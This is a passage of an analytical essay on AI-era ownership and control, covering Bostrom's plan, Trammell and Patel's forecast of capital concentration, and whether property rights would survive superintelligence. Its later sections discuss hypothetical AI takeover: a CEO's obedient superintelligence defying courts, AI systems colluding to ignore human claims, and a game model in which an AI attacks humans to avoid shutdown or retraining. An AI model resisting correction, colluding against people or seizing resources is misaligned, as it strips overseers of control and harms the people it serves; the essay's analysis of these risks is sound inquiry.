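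Bostrom could fairly answer that a national project wouldn't give Americans equal influence either. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned about it only after he became president.

Another objection is that the model would reward founders and early investors, some of whom critics blame for making AI more dangerous, and would make their fortunes look legitimate. Governments could tax those fortunes heavily, short of confiscation, and still follow the model, but taxes wouldn't reduce the founders' votes. People who think nobody should build superintelligence yet have a more basic objection, since opening the companies to more investors could give the companies more money to build it.

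The promise not to nationalize is also hard to make binding. A later Congress could repeal it, and it is uncertain whether any share rights would survive superintelligence. Bostrom hopes that foreign shareholders and data centres abroad would make a government hesitate to nationalize. But the more of an AI company foreigners owned, the more American officials might see it as a security problem. In June 2026 they barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using its best models, so they would be unlikely to welcome the Chinese government as a voting shareholder.

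## The forecast that the owners of capital end up with nearly everything

Bostrom's plan depends on many people around the world owning shares in AI companies. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect ownership to become increasingly concentrated unless governments prevent it. They argue that once machines can do all the work that production needs, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs, and in particular to those who save the most.

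Philip Trammell is an economist at the research group Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel is the podcaster who interviewed Aschenbrenner. Their title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow indefinitely. He reasoned that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so their share of wealth rises until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that inequality probably will grow in the way he described in the future.

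Rudolf Laine had made a similar forecast in the 2024 essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Laine argued that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded, and it had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. If AI can do the work of the best engineers, anyone rich enough can rent as many copies as they like, and a brilliant newcomer without money can no longer sell their talent. As Scott Alexander summarizes the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, everyone would also get about equally good investment advice from AI, so all fortunes would grow at about the same rate and the distribution of wealth would stop changing. Trammell and Patel go further and expect the gaps to keep widening.

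### Why accumulating capital has lowered its own return

Capital means everything productive other than labour, such as buildings, vehicles, computers and software. A delivery firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth van and almost nothing from its fifteenth. If van owners all save and buy more vans, the rent on a van drops, and drivers can ask for higher pay because they are now scarce. The rent may drop so far that the owners together earn less than before.

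Vans and drivers are then gross complements, which means that accumulating one lowers its share of income. If the vans drive themselves, the fifteenth van is nearly as useful as the tenth, as long as there are parcels to deliver. The owners' share of income then rises as they buy more vans, so vans and drivers are gross substitutes.

Most evidence suggests that capital and labour have been complements so far. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between about 20 and 40%, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Piketty's main evidence to the contrary comes from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was unusually scarce and its share of income dipped instead of rising. Heavy regulation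 of capital at the time could explain the dip.

### How full automation would change capital's share

Economists measure how easily producers can switch between capital and labour by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for output with a constant elasticity is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and *a* sets how much capital matters. If competition pays each input what one more unit of it would add to output, capital's share of income is

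aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, and capital receives 30% of income. The table shows what happens if capital per worker then grows tenfold.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital's share | Income per unit of capital | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 4% | Falls 98% | Rise 88% |
| 1 | 30% | Falls 80% | Double |
| 2 | About 58% | Falls 48% | Rise 65% |

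At an elasticity of 2, each unit of capital earns about half as much as before, but there are ten times as many units. With a hundred times the original capital, capital's share of income would be 81%, and with ten thousand times it would be 98%. Wages rise in every row, so workers in this model can get richer while their share of income shrinks towards zero.

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, but production wouldn't depend on them. The essay doesn't predict when this will happen.

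National statistics don't yet show AI shifting income from workers to the owners of capital. Labour's share of American business income fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, according to Haver Analytics. Its figures up to early 2026 show no further fall that AI might explain.

### Who owns capital now

If nearly all income came from capital, income inequality would come to resemble inequality of ownership, which is much greater. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of that stock, and the poorer half own 1%. The highest Gini coefficient for income recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

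The figure for stock is probably the better guide, because the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to a robot factory. The land under it isn't worth much by itself either, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less as sources of income.

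Companies that don't sell shares to the public have even fewer owners, and they now account for 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. One likely reason is that more of a company's value lies in secret technology, which only large investors can afford to examine.

Trammell and Patel noted that a saver couldn't put retirement money directly into xAI, but Anthropic and xAI's parent, SpaceX, have both since gone public. However, by the time Anthropic listed, its founders, staff and private backers had already received most of the gains to date. In a June 2026 conversation with Patel, Trammell guessed that investing in the whole market would get easier in the long run, despite the recent growth of private companies.

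### Why the gap would keep growing

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising because the rich usually save a larger fraction of their income and earn higher returns.

Small differences in returns are enough to produce large gaps in wealth. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, but one earns 20% a year and the other 15%. The ratio between their fortunes grows by about 4.3% a year (1.20/1.15), so it doubles about every 16 years. After a century, the first fortune is about 70 times the second, though the second has also grown more than a millionfold.

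The same thing happens if both fortunes earn 20% but the owner of the second spends a quarter of the income, because the second fortune again grows by 15% a year. The argument therefore doesn't depend on better access to private companies, and it would hold even if Trammell is right that small investors will find it easier to buy into the whole market.

Until now, other forces have limited such gaps. As the rich accumulated capital, their returns fell and wages rose, and the young could save from those wages. New entrepreneurs also overtook people with old fortunes. Full automation would weaken the effect of accumulated capital on returns and wages. If investor-owned AI systems did the work of entrepreneurs, it would also end the rise of new entrepreneurs past the old rich.

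### Who inherits

In the model, nearly all wealth ends up with people who start rich, save nearly everything, take the right amount of risk and can stop their heirs from spending the money. The right amount of risk is close to that set by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investment each year either triples the stake or loses it, with equal chances. Someone who always stakes everything gains 50% a year on average but has a 99.9% chance of being bankrupt within ten years. Someone who follows the Kelly rule stakes a quarter of their wealth each year, and their fortune typically grows by about 6% a year. Among people with equal saving rates and the same investments to choose from, those who invest roughly this way almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

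A family that spent its fortune could never rebuild it from wages, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to set up trusts that pay out slowly, perhaps with AI trustees that heirs can't persuade to pay faster. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow the growth of one that earned several times as much.

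Fortunes might also shrink because families divide them among many children. A family earning 20% a year while others earn 15% multiplies its relative wealth by about 3.6 in 30 years, so if each parent left the money to four children while other families stayed the same size, each child would be relatively poorer than the parent. Alexander raises this possibility on Astral Codex Ten but doubts it would matter much, since some plutocrats would keep their fortunes whole. He thinks inequality between generations might be more interesting. At extreme growth rates, a person who had saved part of a modest basic income for a thousand years would be immensely richer than anyone born recently.

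Countries would have much the same problem as individuals. Over roughly the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines make their workers far more productive. If production no longer needed workers, a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

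### Whether capital would grow without limit

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but sees no reason why the share must approach 100%. That would require human labour to become worthless at everything or capital to outgrow labour forever. People add to capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. If the return ever falls below that level, they stop adding to it, perhaps with capital's share at 60 or 70%.

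A few percentage points of depreciation can determine whether capital ever stops accumulating. In the example above, at an elasticity of 2, a unit of capital earns 0.09 + 0.21/√K. If these are annual figures, the return starts at 30% and falls towards 9% as capital grows, without reaching it. Suppose savers want 3% a year after depreciation. If machines lose 5% of their value annually, capital must earn 8%, so accumulation never stops. If they lose 10%, capital must earn 13%, and accumulation stops when there is about 28 times as much capital as at the start. Capital's share of income is then 69%.

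Albrecht thinks fast progress would raise the hurdle, because each new generation of AI hardware makes the last one less valuable. He considers a loss of 30% a year plausible, which would put the hurdle at about 33%. But chips become obsolete because better ones are available, so the world's computing power can keep growing quickly while each chip loses its resale value. If progress stopped, chips would lose value only through physical wear, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 5% a year.

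Trammell and Patel also have in mind much higher returns than today's. A robot that could build a copy of itself in a year would return about 100% before wear, far above Albrecht's hurdle. Much of this dispute is therefore about how fast an automated economy could copy its own machines and how soon it would run short of land, energy or minerals. Trammell and Patel expect such shortages eventually, and a growing share of income would then go to the owners of natural resources.

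Albrecht's objection matters more for workers' income than for who owns capital. If capital's share of income stopped at 69%, workers would still receive almost a third of a much larger total. But the most patient savers could keep buying out everyone else, so ownership of capital could still become extremely concentrated.

### Whether people will still pay for human work

Machines might do every job and people might still pay for the human version of some of them. Trammell worked out the best case for this himself, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

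u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of things machines make and L is the quantity of things that only people can provide, such as live concerts. The person cares much more about machine-made things, which can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, while concerts can provide at most 1. But the supply of people is fixed, so let L stay at 1 while K grows. Prices follow what one more unit is worth to the buyer. When K is 1, labour receives about 9% of spending. When K is 10, another machine-made thing is worth almost nothing, and labour receives about 99%.

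Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that many people could stay in work. Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" of teachers, nurses, therapists and others whose presence is part of what the customer wants. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the price buyers paid by 44% for human-made prints and 21% for AI-made ones. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may shrink but expects it to remain substantial.

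Trammell's main reply is that machines will keep providing new things to want. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend everything else on singers. People today spend almost nothing on singers, because they would rather have cars and phones. Coca-Cola's original drink likewise fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, as companies invented other sodas.

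Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi might not accept a ride with a human driver even if it were free, and someone who goes to a concert gives up an evening of machine-made entertainment. Forethought admits that this may not hold everywhere, since people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers.

Trammell also points to how little is spent on human performance today, with arts, entertainment and recreation making up 1.1% of the American economy. Imas replied in the conversation with Patel that performers are the wrong comparison. A patient might be happy for AI to do everything except deliver the diagnosis, and health care is a far larger industry than music. Nobody has good data yet on how much people would pay to keep a human in such jobs.

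The strongest argument against labour keeping its share is that the fortunes of rich people will diverge depending on what they want. If some want human company and services while others want to build more data centres or settle space, the second group will never have enough. It will therefore save more and end up with most of the wealth, and the economy's spending will come to resemble that group's. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps nearly all his wealth in Meta. Imas thought few people want wealth for its own sake, but he had no answer when told that a few might be enough.

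### Taxing capital that can move

In the example of the two fortunes, a tax that cut the larger one's return from 20% to 15% would stop the ratio between them from growing. A flat tax wouldn't stop it, since taking half of both returns would leave them at 10% and 7.5%, and the ratio would still double about every 30 years. This is why Trammell and Patel want a tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth.

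They want the tax to be global because owners can move their capital to wherever taxes are lowest. Owners don't have to ship their existing machines abroad to do this, since they can build new ones there. For example, an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could reinvest all the returns in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor would have twice as much there as in the other country after about eight years. At 100% a year, it would take about seven months.

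Full automation would also remove the main reason to keep capital where skilled people live. Robot factories could operate in an empty desert, at sea or eventually in space. Tax havens today stay fairly small because their economies depend on their populations, so larger countries can easily pressure them. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. But a haven full of self-copying factories might outgrow the rest of the world and become too strong for other countries to pressure.

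Land can't move, so governments could tax it without driving it away, but such a tax can't raise more than natural resources earn, which for now is only about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year and taxing large inheritances more heavily, reasoning that people care less about their heirs' money than about their own. Their remaining hope for a global tax, which they call "tenuous", is that AI will help governments monitor one another and make binding promises.

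Albrecht objects that even a perfectly enforced global tax could hurt workers, because savers can avoid it by not saving. In the earlier case where accumulation stops at 28 times the starting capital, if governments take half of what savers earn after depreciation, savers who insist on 3% need 6% before tax. The return that capital must earn before tax and depreciation therefore rises from 13% to 16%. In the long run, capital per worker falls by two thirds and wages fall by 30%. The tax raises only a little over half of what workers lose, so they are worse off even if the government gives them all the revenue.

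Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, and think it would do so more than a capital tax does today. They would accept slower growth to limit inequality. Their case is much stronger after full automation, when few people depend on wages, than in the decades before it. A government that imposed a heavy capital tax too early could easily do what Albrecht fears.

Laine doubted that redistribution would be high on the political agenda, but Alexander thinks democratic governments may well redistribute wealth. He argues that voters tolerate large fortunes partly because capitalism produces growth, and that they may be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". This assumes voters still have power. Trammell and Patel think they could keep it even after their labour loses its value.

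### Whether wealth matters if everyone can consume enough

Some critics deny that such concentrated ownership would be a problem. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* asks whether it matters who owns the robots if the robots meet every material desire. The economist Tom Holden argued that only inequality in consumption matters, so governments should tax spending and not investment. Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing Holden's view in *Dos Capital*, says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth even if other people owned galaxies.

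Trammell and Patel added a partial concession to their essay in January 2026. If saving alone can keep the economy growing, they say, a flat consumption tax with the revenue shared equally would give everyone an income without discouraging saving. But it wouldn't stop capital from ending up with very few owners, so they think it isn't enough for people who worry about the political effects of concentrated wealth.

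The critics have a good case if the only question is how well people live. At the growth rates in the example, a very small tax could make everyone rich by today's standards. But a billionaire who spends little and reinvests the rest may still have a great deal of influence. Mowshowitz accepts this, and thinks the better reason to fear inequality is that enough wealth soon becomes power.

### From income to control

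Trammell and Patel's model predicts who receives income, not who controls advanced AI, although Patel's own summary describes the heirs of today's AI investors as "controlling all the galaxies". A forecast of control based on the model must also assume that people rather than AIs own the capital, that property rights survive, that governments leave the important decisions to owners, and that owners have votes or can buy them.

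The last assumption already fails at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google hold large stakes but can't vote for directors. If Anthropic came to earn a large part of the world's income, both companies would become extremely rich, as the economic model predicts, but they still wouldn't decide whether the grid operator got its copy of the newest AI model.

Wealth could buy control in other ways. An investor who can't outvote Anthropic's founders could fund a rival. If Laine is right about talent, that would become easier, because the investor could rent AI systems to do the research instead of recruiting scarce human researchers. The rival would still need chips, and the government would have to permit it or at least not interfere. A rich investor might also pay for political campaigns or buy newspapers. But a state strong enough to tax the largest fortunes steeply could probably also give their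 owners orders, so the forecast of extreme wealth fits best with governments that are weak, divided or friendly to the rich.

The difference between income and control also affects the remedies. Trammell suggested to Patel that a government could use a broad tax to buy shares in companies such as Anthropic and give them to everyone. If those were ordinary Anthropic shares, each citizen would get part of the profits, but the founders could still outvote all the citizens combined.

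## Whether property rights would survive advanced AI

Shareholders can't collect a dividend or make a vote count without other people's help. If a government gave every citizen shares in Anthropic, the shares would be useful only as long as somebody honoured them. The forecast that the owners of capital will end up with nearly everything also depends on their ownership being honoured, perhaps for centuries.

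Suppose a pension fund owns shares in an AI company, and the directors declare a dividend. Managers have to send the money. Most American investors don't appear on a company's list of shareholders, so a central depository and a broker also have to keep accurate records and pass the payment along. If the money doesn't arrive, the fund can sue, but a judge's order still has to be carried out by bank staff, court officers and, as a last resort, the police.

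With advanced AI, this chain could break if the state took the shares, the insiders who direct the AI ignored the shareholders, or AI systems stopped honouring human claims.

### If the state takes the shares

American law makes expropriating a company slow and expensive, but a government can change its laws. Governments also avoid expropriation because they want people to keep investing. A government that seizes a factory without paying for it will struggle to find anyone to build another.

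Full automation would weaken this restraint. A government that took over factories able to copy themselves wouldn't need the old owners' expertise, or private savers to build more. It would still need AI systems that obeyed its officials, which the company's engineers might be able to withhold for a while.

A government can also take part of what people own through taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine heirs owning galaxies in an essay that calls for steep taxes on wealth. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this strange, and regards such taxes as the mild form of not respecting private property. The essay doesn't contradict itself, since it proposes the tax to prevent heirs from owning that much. But he is right that even friendly governments may not let people keep all of such fortunes.

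### If insiders ignore the shareholders

*On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a chief executive who has made a superintelligence obey him personally. It argues that if the board told him it had the legal right to remove him, he probably would not step down. Like Forethought's concern about a chief executive with AGI, the example depends on the AI being able to help him defy a court.

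Scott Alexander replied in the comments that this would be hard to arrange. He expects companies to keep training models on a written specification that requires them to serve users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. A chief executive who wanted to change that secretly would have to replace the alignment team with loyal, extremely competent people. They would then have to retrain every important model, probably over months, without anyone alerting the government. Alexander compared this to a hospital's chief executive getting the staff to poison the patients he dislikes. Another commenter found it easier to imagine a whole company turning its AI against outsiders, because none of the victims would be staff.

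Shareholders could lose out even without such a plot. In Alexander's version, the AI defers to the company's board, but obeying the directors doesn't necessarily serve the shareholders. Executives and engineers write the specification, and shareholders can influence it only by replacing or suing the directors. If superintelligence arrived between annual meetings, shareholders would probably be too late, and where founders hold most of the votes, the other shareholders couldn't replace the directors anyway.

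Insiders could deprive shareholders of the company's wealth without cancelling their shares. They could reinvest all the profit, as fast-growing companies often do, and continue for decades. Shareholders would then own part of an immensely valuable company but receive nothing from it. They could still sell their shares, but only while buyers expected the company to pay out one day. Once buyers stopped expecting that, the shares would be worth very little, possibly without anyone having broken a law.

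Alexander thinks money would probably keep some value if people stayed in control, because insiders would need help from officials and business leaders, many of them rich, and nobody would have time to design a new economic order during the transition. This is a fair reason to expect some property to survive, but a weaker one to expect equal protection for everyone's property, since insiders could reward the few hundred people whose help they needed and neglect the rest.

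### If AI systems stop honouring human claims

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, finds it odd to suppose that AI could become so capable and still be controlled by people under 2025 property law. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it. If abundance came instead, he expects common ideas about property would change considerably.

In remarks that Mowshowitz collected, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, compared having a legal claim on a superintelligent system to showing the sea an index card that reads "I OWN YOU". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that property rights had not survived changes this large in the past.

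*On Owning Galaxies* explains why the law might fail to protect property. Property has always rested on force, whether the owner's or the state's, and a superintelligence would have more force than either. It could keep the universe for its own purposes, or give the universe to people who might later replace the superintelligence with another AI. Even an AI that obeyed the letter of the law could persuade people to sign away their property. If there were many AIs, they might recognize one another's claims and ignore human ones, much as people ignore the territories that dogs mark.

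These arguments show that present law can't be assumed to last. They are less useful for estimating how likely it is to fail, because they mostly describe what an AI with its own goals would do. If developers succeed in training AI systems to obey the law, the systems will presumably pay dividends too. Whether they succeed is a question about alignment that can't be answered with economic models of ownership.

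Economists often set aside the question of whether property rights would survive advanced AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems competing with people for energy, land or minerals might capture all physical capital. The AI systems would then decide people's incomes, which could be zero. The rest of the paper assumes that this doesn't happen. That assumption is reasonable in a study of taxes and benefits, but it means the paper's conclusions aren't evidence that property rights would last.

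### How owners could keep their rights and lose their power

Today's owners could also lose control even if property rights hold. A commenter on Patel's essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* objects that groups rarely keep their political power after losing their economic power, citing the European aristocracy.

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of Europe's productive capital and ran most of its governments. Industry needed huge investments, so landowners seemed well placed to own it too. Within a century or two, they became minor figures. In Britain, this happened largely without anyone confiscating their land.

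The new fortunes came from businesses that often started small. A mill owner could borrow enough for one mill, then build the second out of the profits of the first, so landowners never got the chance to buy in. Landlords had been able to take nearly all of a farmer's surplus because they knew what a field would yield. They could charge an industrialist rent too, but they couldn't take nearly all of his surplus, because they competed with one another and couldn't tell how much a mill would earn.

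Owners of capital could try to avoid the landowners' fate by buying a stake in every company. An index fund does roughly this, but it leaves out new firms and those that never sell shares to the public. If an AI system could start a firm with very little money and finance its growth from earnings, outside investors might never be able to buy a stake in the firm.

Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do. That gap would grow if the managers were AI systems making thousands of decisions an hour in industries that no shareholder understood. Shareholders could keep the right to dismiss the AI managers but not know when to use it.

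Even small losses of ownership add up. Suppose the original owners lose 1% of their share of the world's capital to newcomers in each round of investment. After *n* rounds they have 0.99^n of their original share, which is about half after 69 rounds. If they lose half in each round, they have about 3% of it left after five. Nobody knows how long a round would last, but faster growth would probably shorten it.

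The owners need not become poor as their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy doubles in each round, owners who lose half their share each time stay as rich as they were, and those who lose only 1% of it nearly double their wealth. They could live better than anyone does today even as their influence over the economy shrank to almost nothing.

Trammell and Patel expect the opposite, because in their model AI systems owned by investors do the work of entrepreneurs, and no newcomers overtake those who are already rich. The disagreement is about who owns the new firms. If AI systems can't legally own anything, every new firm belongs to some person, and the leak only moves wealth from some people to others. Humans as a whole lose wealth only if AI systems can own capital, or control it so completely that a human's legal ownership makes no difference.

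The comparison with the aristocracy has limits too. Cheap American grain drove down farm rents in the late 19th century, and governments answerable to more voters taxed large inheritances. Landowners might have done better without those two changes, and some who owned coal or London land did very well despite them.

### Whether AI systems would fear setting a precedent

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would have a reason to leave human property alone. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

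Assadi's example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take all of it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't do it mainly because every other owner would wonder whether their property would be taken next. People who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing, so there would soon be less to buy. AI systems with wages and savings could reason the same way about robbing humans. That reasoning would hold even if people no longer did useful work and lived entirely on rents and dividends.

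Patel makes a similar case with retirees. He says Americans who earn six figures give roughly a fifth of their income to old people because the alternatives are to become outlaws or emigrate. AI systems might tolerate supporting us for the same reason, provided the tax was moderate. But workers expect to be old one day, and retirees vote. An AI system can't expect to become human, so it would need some other reason to identify with the people it supports.

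In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that owners could single out one group and take its property. Alaskans do useful work, could fight back and are much like other Americans, but humans would produce nothing if AI systems did all the work. The AI systems could take everything from humans and agree to leave every productive AI alone, so no AI that was still useful would have much to fear from the precedent.

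Assadi replied that useful AI systems will become obsolete too. If there are weak, middling and strong systems, the weak ones can foresee becoming useless and will still want to keep their savings, so they should oppose a rule that the useless lose everything. The strong ones might never become obsolete, but they employ the others, who could strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the strong ones could seize the others' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, which makes such a conquest more tempting than a war for land. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might threaten to destroy the computers first. Neither could say how easy it would be to protect the computers.

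Assadi accepts that the defence fails if one AI system becomes stronger than everyone else combined, because there would then be no other owners to frighten. From noisy historical data on how fast research improves software, he estimates a 50% chance that AI's improvement of its own software could become self-accelerating. He then lowers the chance of such an explosion to 5 to 10%, because the supply of chips wouldn't grow as quickly and the AI would have to generate all its own data. This reduction is his own judgement, and the defence depends heavily on it.

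AI systems might also cooperate well enough to agree on a rule that excludes only humans. Mowshowitz expects something like this if people lose power but still hold a large share of the wealth. Assadi doubts that AI systems could trust one another so fully. They would still have secrets, and if two parties built a third AI to enforce their agreement, each would have to worry that the other had hidden a flaw in it.

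Someone might break the norm even when doing so was foolish. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. If 140 such AIs acted independently, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one did it. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought the other AIs might police the offender.

Assadi's proposal would not keep people in charge either. If AI systems are allowed to own property, they would probably invest it better than people do, and Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all the capital even if they respect every human claim. The proposal might therefore protect people's savings but make them lose their share of capital faster.

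It is also unclear why a company would build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi answers that companies would have to train AI systems to want to repay the cost of creating them, which would give companies a commercial reason to work on alignment. Filan replies that a company able to do that could train its AI to do whatever it was told, and people would then hardly need the protection of property rights. Assadi's best answer is that later generations of AI may drift from the goals of the first, and property rights would then be a second line of defence.

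### Whether trade could keep the peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to have property rights, but for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that such rights would make trading with people more profitable than fighting them.

Their model has two players, humans and an AI whose goals differ from ours. Each can attack the other or ignore it. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down or retraining it, which its owner may legally do at any time. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

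| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The numbers are invented, and the result depends only on their ranking.

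A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, the AI might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing time. In the model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals both have earned 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack would bring. For this to work, the AI must be able to make contracts, own what it earns and sue people who harm it.

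Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the habit of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally mean only that more deals were needed for trade to be worth more than an attack. But discounting can also limit the total value of trade, however many deals are made. If the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal counts for 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/0.0006, or 5,000. With any heavier discounting, trade is always worth less than an attack. At one deal a day, trade is the better choice unless the players discount the future by more than about 20% a year. At one deal a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year, and many patient investors discount the future by more than that. The case for peace is therefore much stronger if people and AI systems trade constantly.

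Property rights make peace worthwhile in this model, but peace also depends on trust. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing.

People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might have it even if AI were better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she comes out ahead by paying a slower accountant $300, because she can bill $500 in that time. An AI that was short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers rather than use its computing time on the job.

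The example works because human workers don't need chips. If the AI were short of energy instead, feeding and housing them would use up energy it needed, and the authors concede that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, since a sudden gain in power could make an attack worthwhile again. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on human workers, so it is the more useful of the two if AI does take over all the work.

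### What happened when governments took property

Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917. The Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned grain from the peasants and moved towards abolishing money. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so expropriation can't account for all of these declines. The government retreated in 1921 and allowed private trade again.

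The Bolsheviks nevertheless stayed in power for seven decades, and the old owners didn't get their factories back. The new government also repudiated the tsars' debts in 1918, and the French families who held Russian bonds waited until 1997 for a settlement of $400 million, a small fraction of what they had lent. Fear of economic collapse may restrain a government, but less so if it cares more about control than about output.

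The French Revolution fits Filan's objection better, because lawmakers took one group's property while protecting the people who bought it. In August 1789 the National Assembly declared property "inviolable and sacred". In November it put the Church's land, perhaps 6 to 10% of the country, at the disposal of the nation, and then sold it. The buyers kept the land under Napoleon and even after the monarchy returned.

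But in 1792 the revolutionaries also confiscated the estates of nobles who had fled abroad, and by 1796 the paper money they had issued against the Church's land was almost worthless. As Assadi would predict, owners who had felt safe in 1789 had some reason to regret the precedent of taking the Church's land.

Portugal's Inquisition singled out a group for much longer. It suspected merchants descended from converted Jews of still practicing Judaism, and it took their assets. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who describes how foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese at all because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. This is the wider damage that Assadi expects, but it didn't stop the Inquisition.

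Britain after 1945 shows how a state can take control and leave owners with their income. The government bought the Bank of England in 1946. It replaced each £100 of the Bank's stock, which had been paying £12 a year, with £400 of government stock paying 3%, which also came to £12. Investors lost their votes but at first kept the same income. The government then nationalized the coal mines and the railways, also with compensation, and the economy didn't collapse. But over the next thirty years, inflation destroyed most of the value of a fixed £12.

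Conquests may be a closer comparison for an encounter with a much stronger power. Assadi points out that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. He regards the removal of the Cherokees as a mistake by the United States, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. Even if he is right, the Cherokees still lost their land, and an AI system that wrongly expected to gain from taking people's property would harm them as much as one that was correct.

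The worst case Assadi discusses is Tasmania, where settlers met a small population that had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. The settlers killed many of the islanders and removed the rest. Assadi concludes that people are in more danger if a powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly than if AI systems join existing companies and markets one at a time.

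### Who gains from each failure

Each way of losing property rights favours a different candidate for control.

| What goes wrong | Who gains control | What investors keep |
|---|---|---|
| The state takes the shares without paying | State officials, if the AI obeys them | Little or nothing |
| The state takes the shares and pays | State officials | An income, which inflation may erode |
| Insiders ignore the shareholders | Founders and chief executives, unless the state stops them | Whatever the insiders choose to pay |
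| AI systems stop honouring human claims | No human group | Whatever the AI systems allow |
| Rights hold, but newcomers and managers gain | Founders of new firms at first, perhaps AI systems later | Growing wealth and a shrinking share |

Founders have more to lose from the collapse of property law than the table suggests. The share that gives Anthropic's founders their voting majority is a legal claim. If courts stopped enforcing such claims, the founders would keep control only if the staff, or the AI, kept obeying them. The founders have good reason to defend property law until they are confident that the AI will obey them without it.

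Investors' property rights depend at every stage on a government strong enough to enforce a court order against a chief executive with a superintelligence, and restrained enough not to take the company for itself. For investors' heirs to end up with nearly everything, governments of that kind would have to last as long as the fortunes do.

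## The forecast that no human group stays in control

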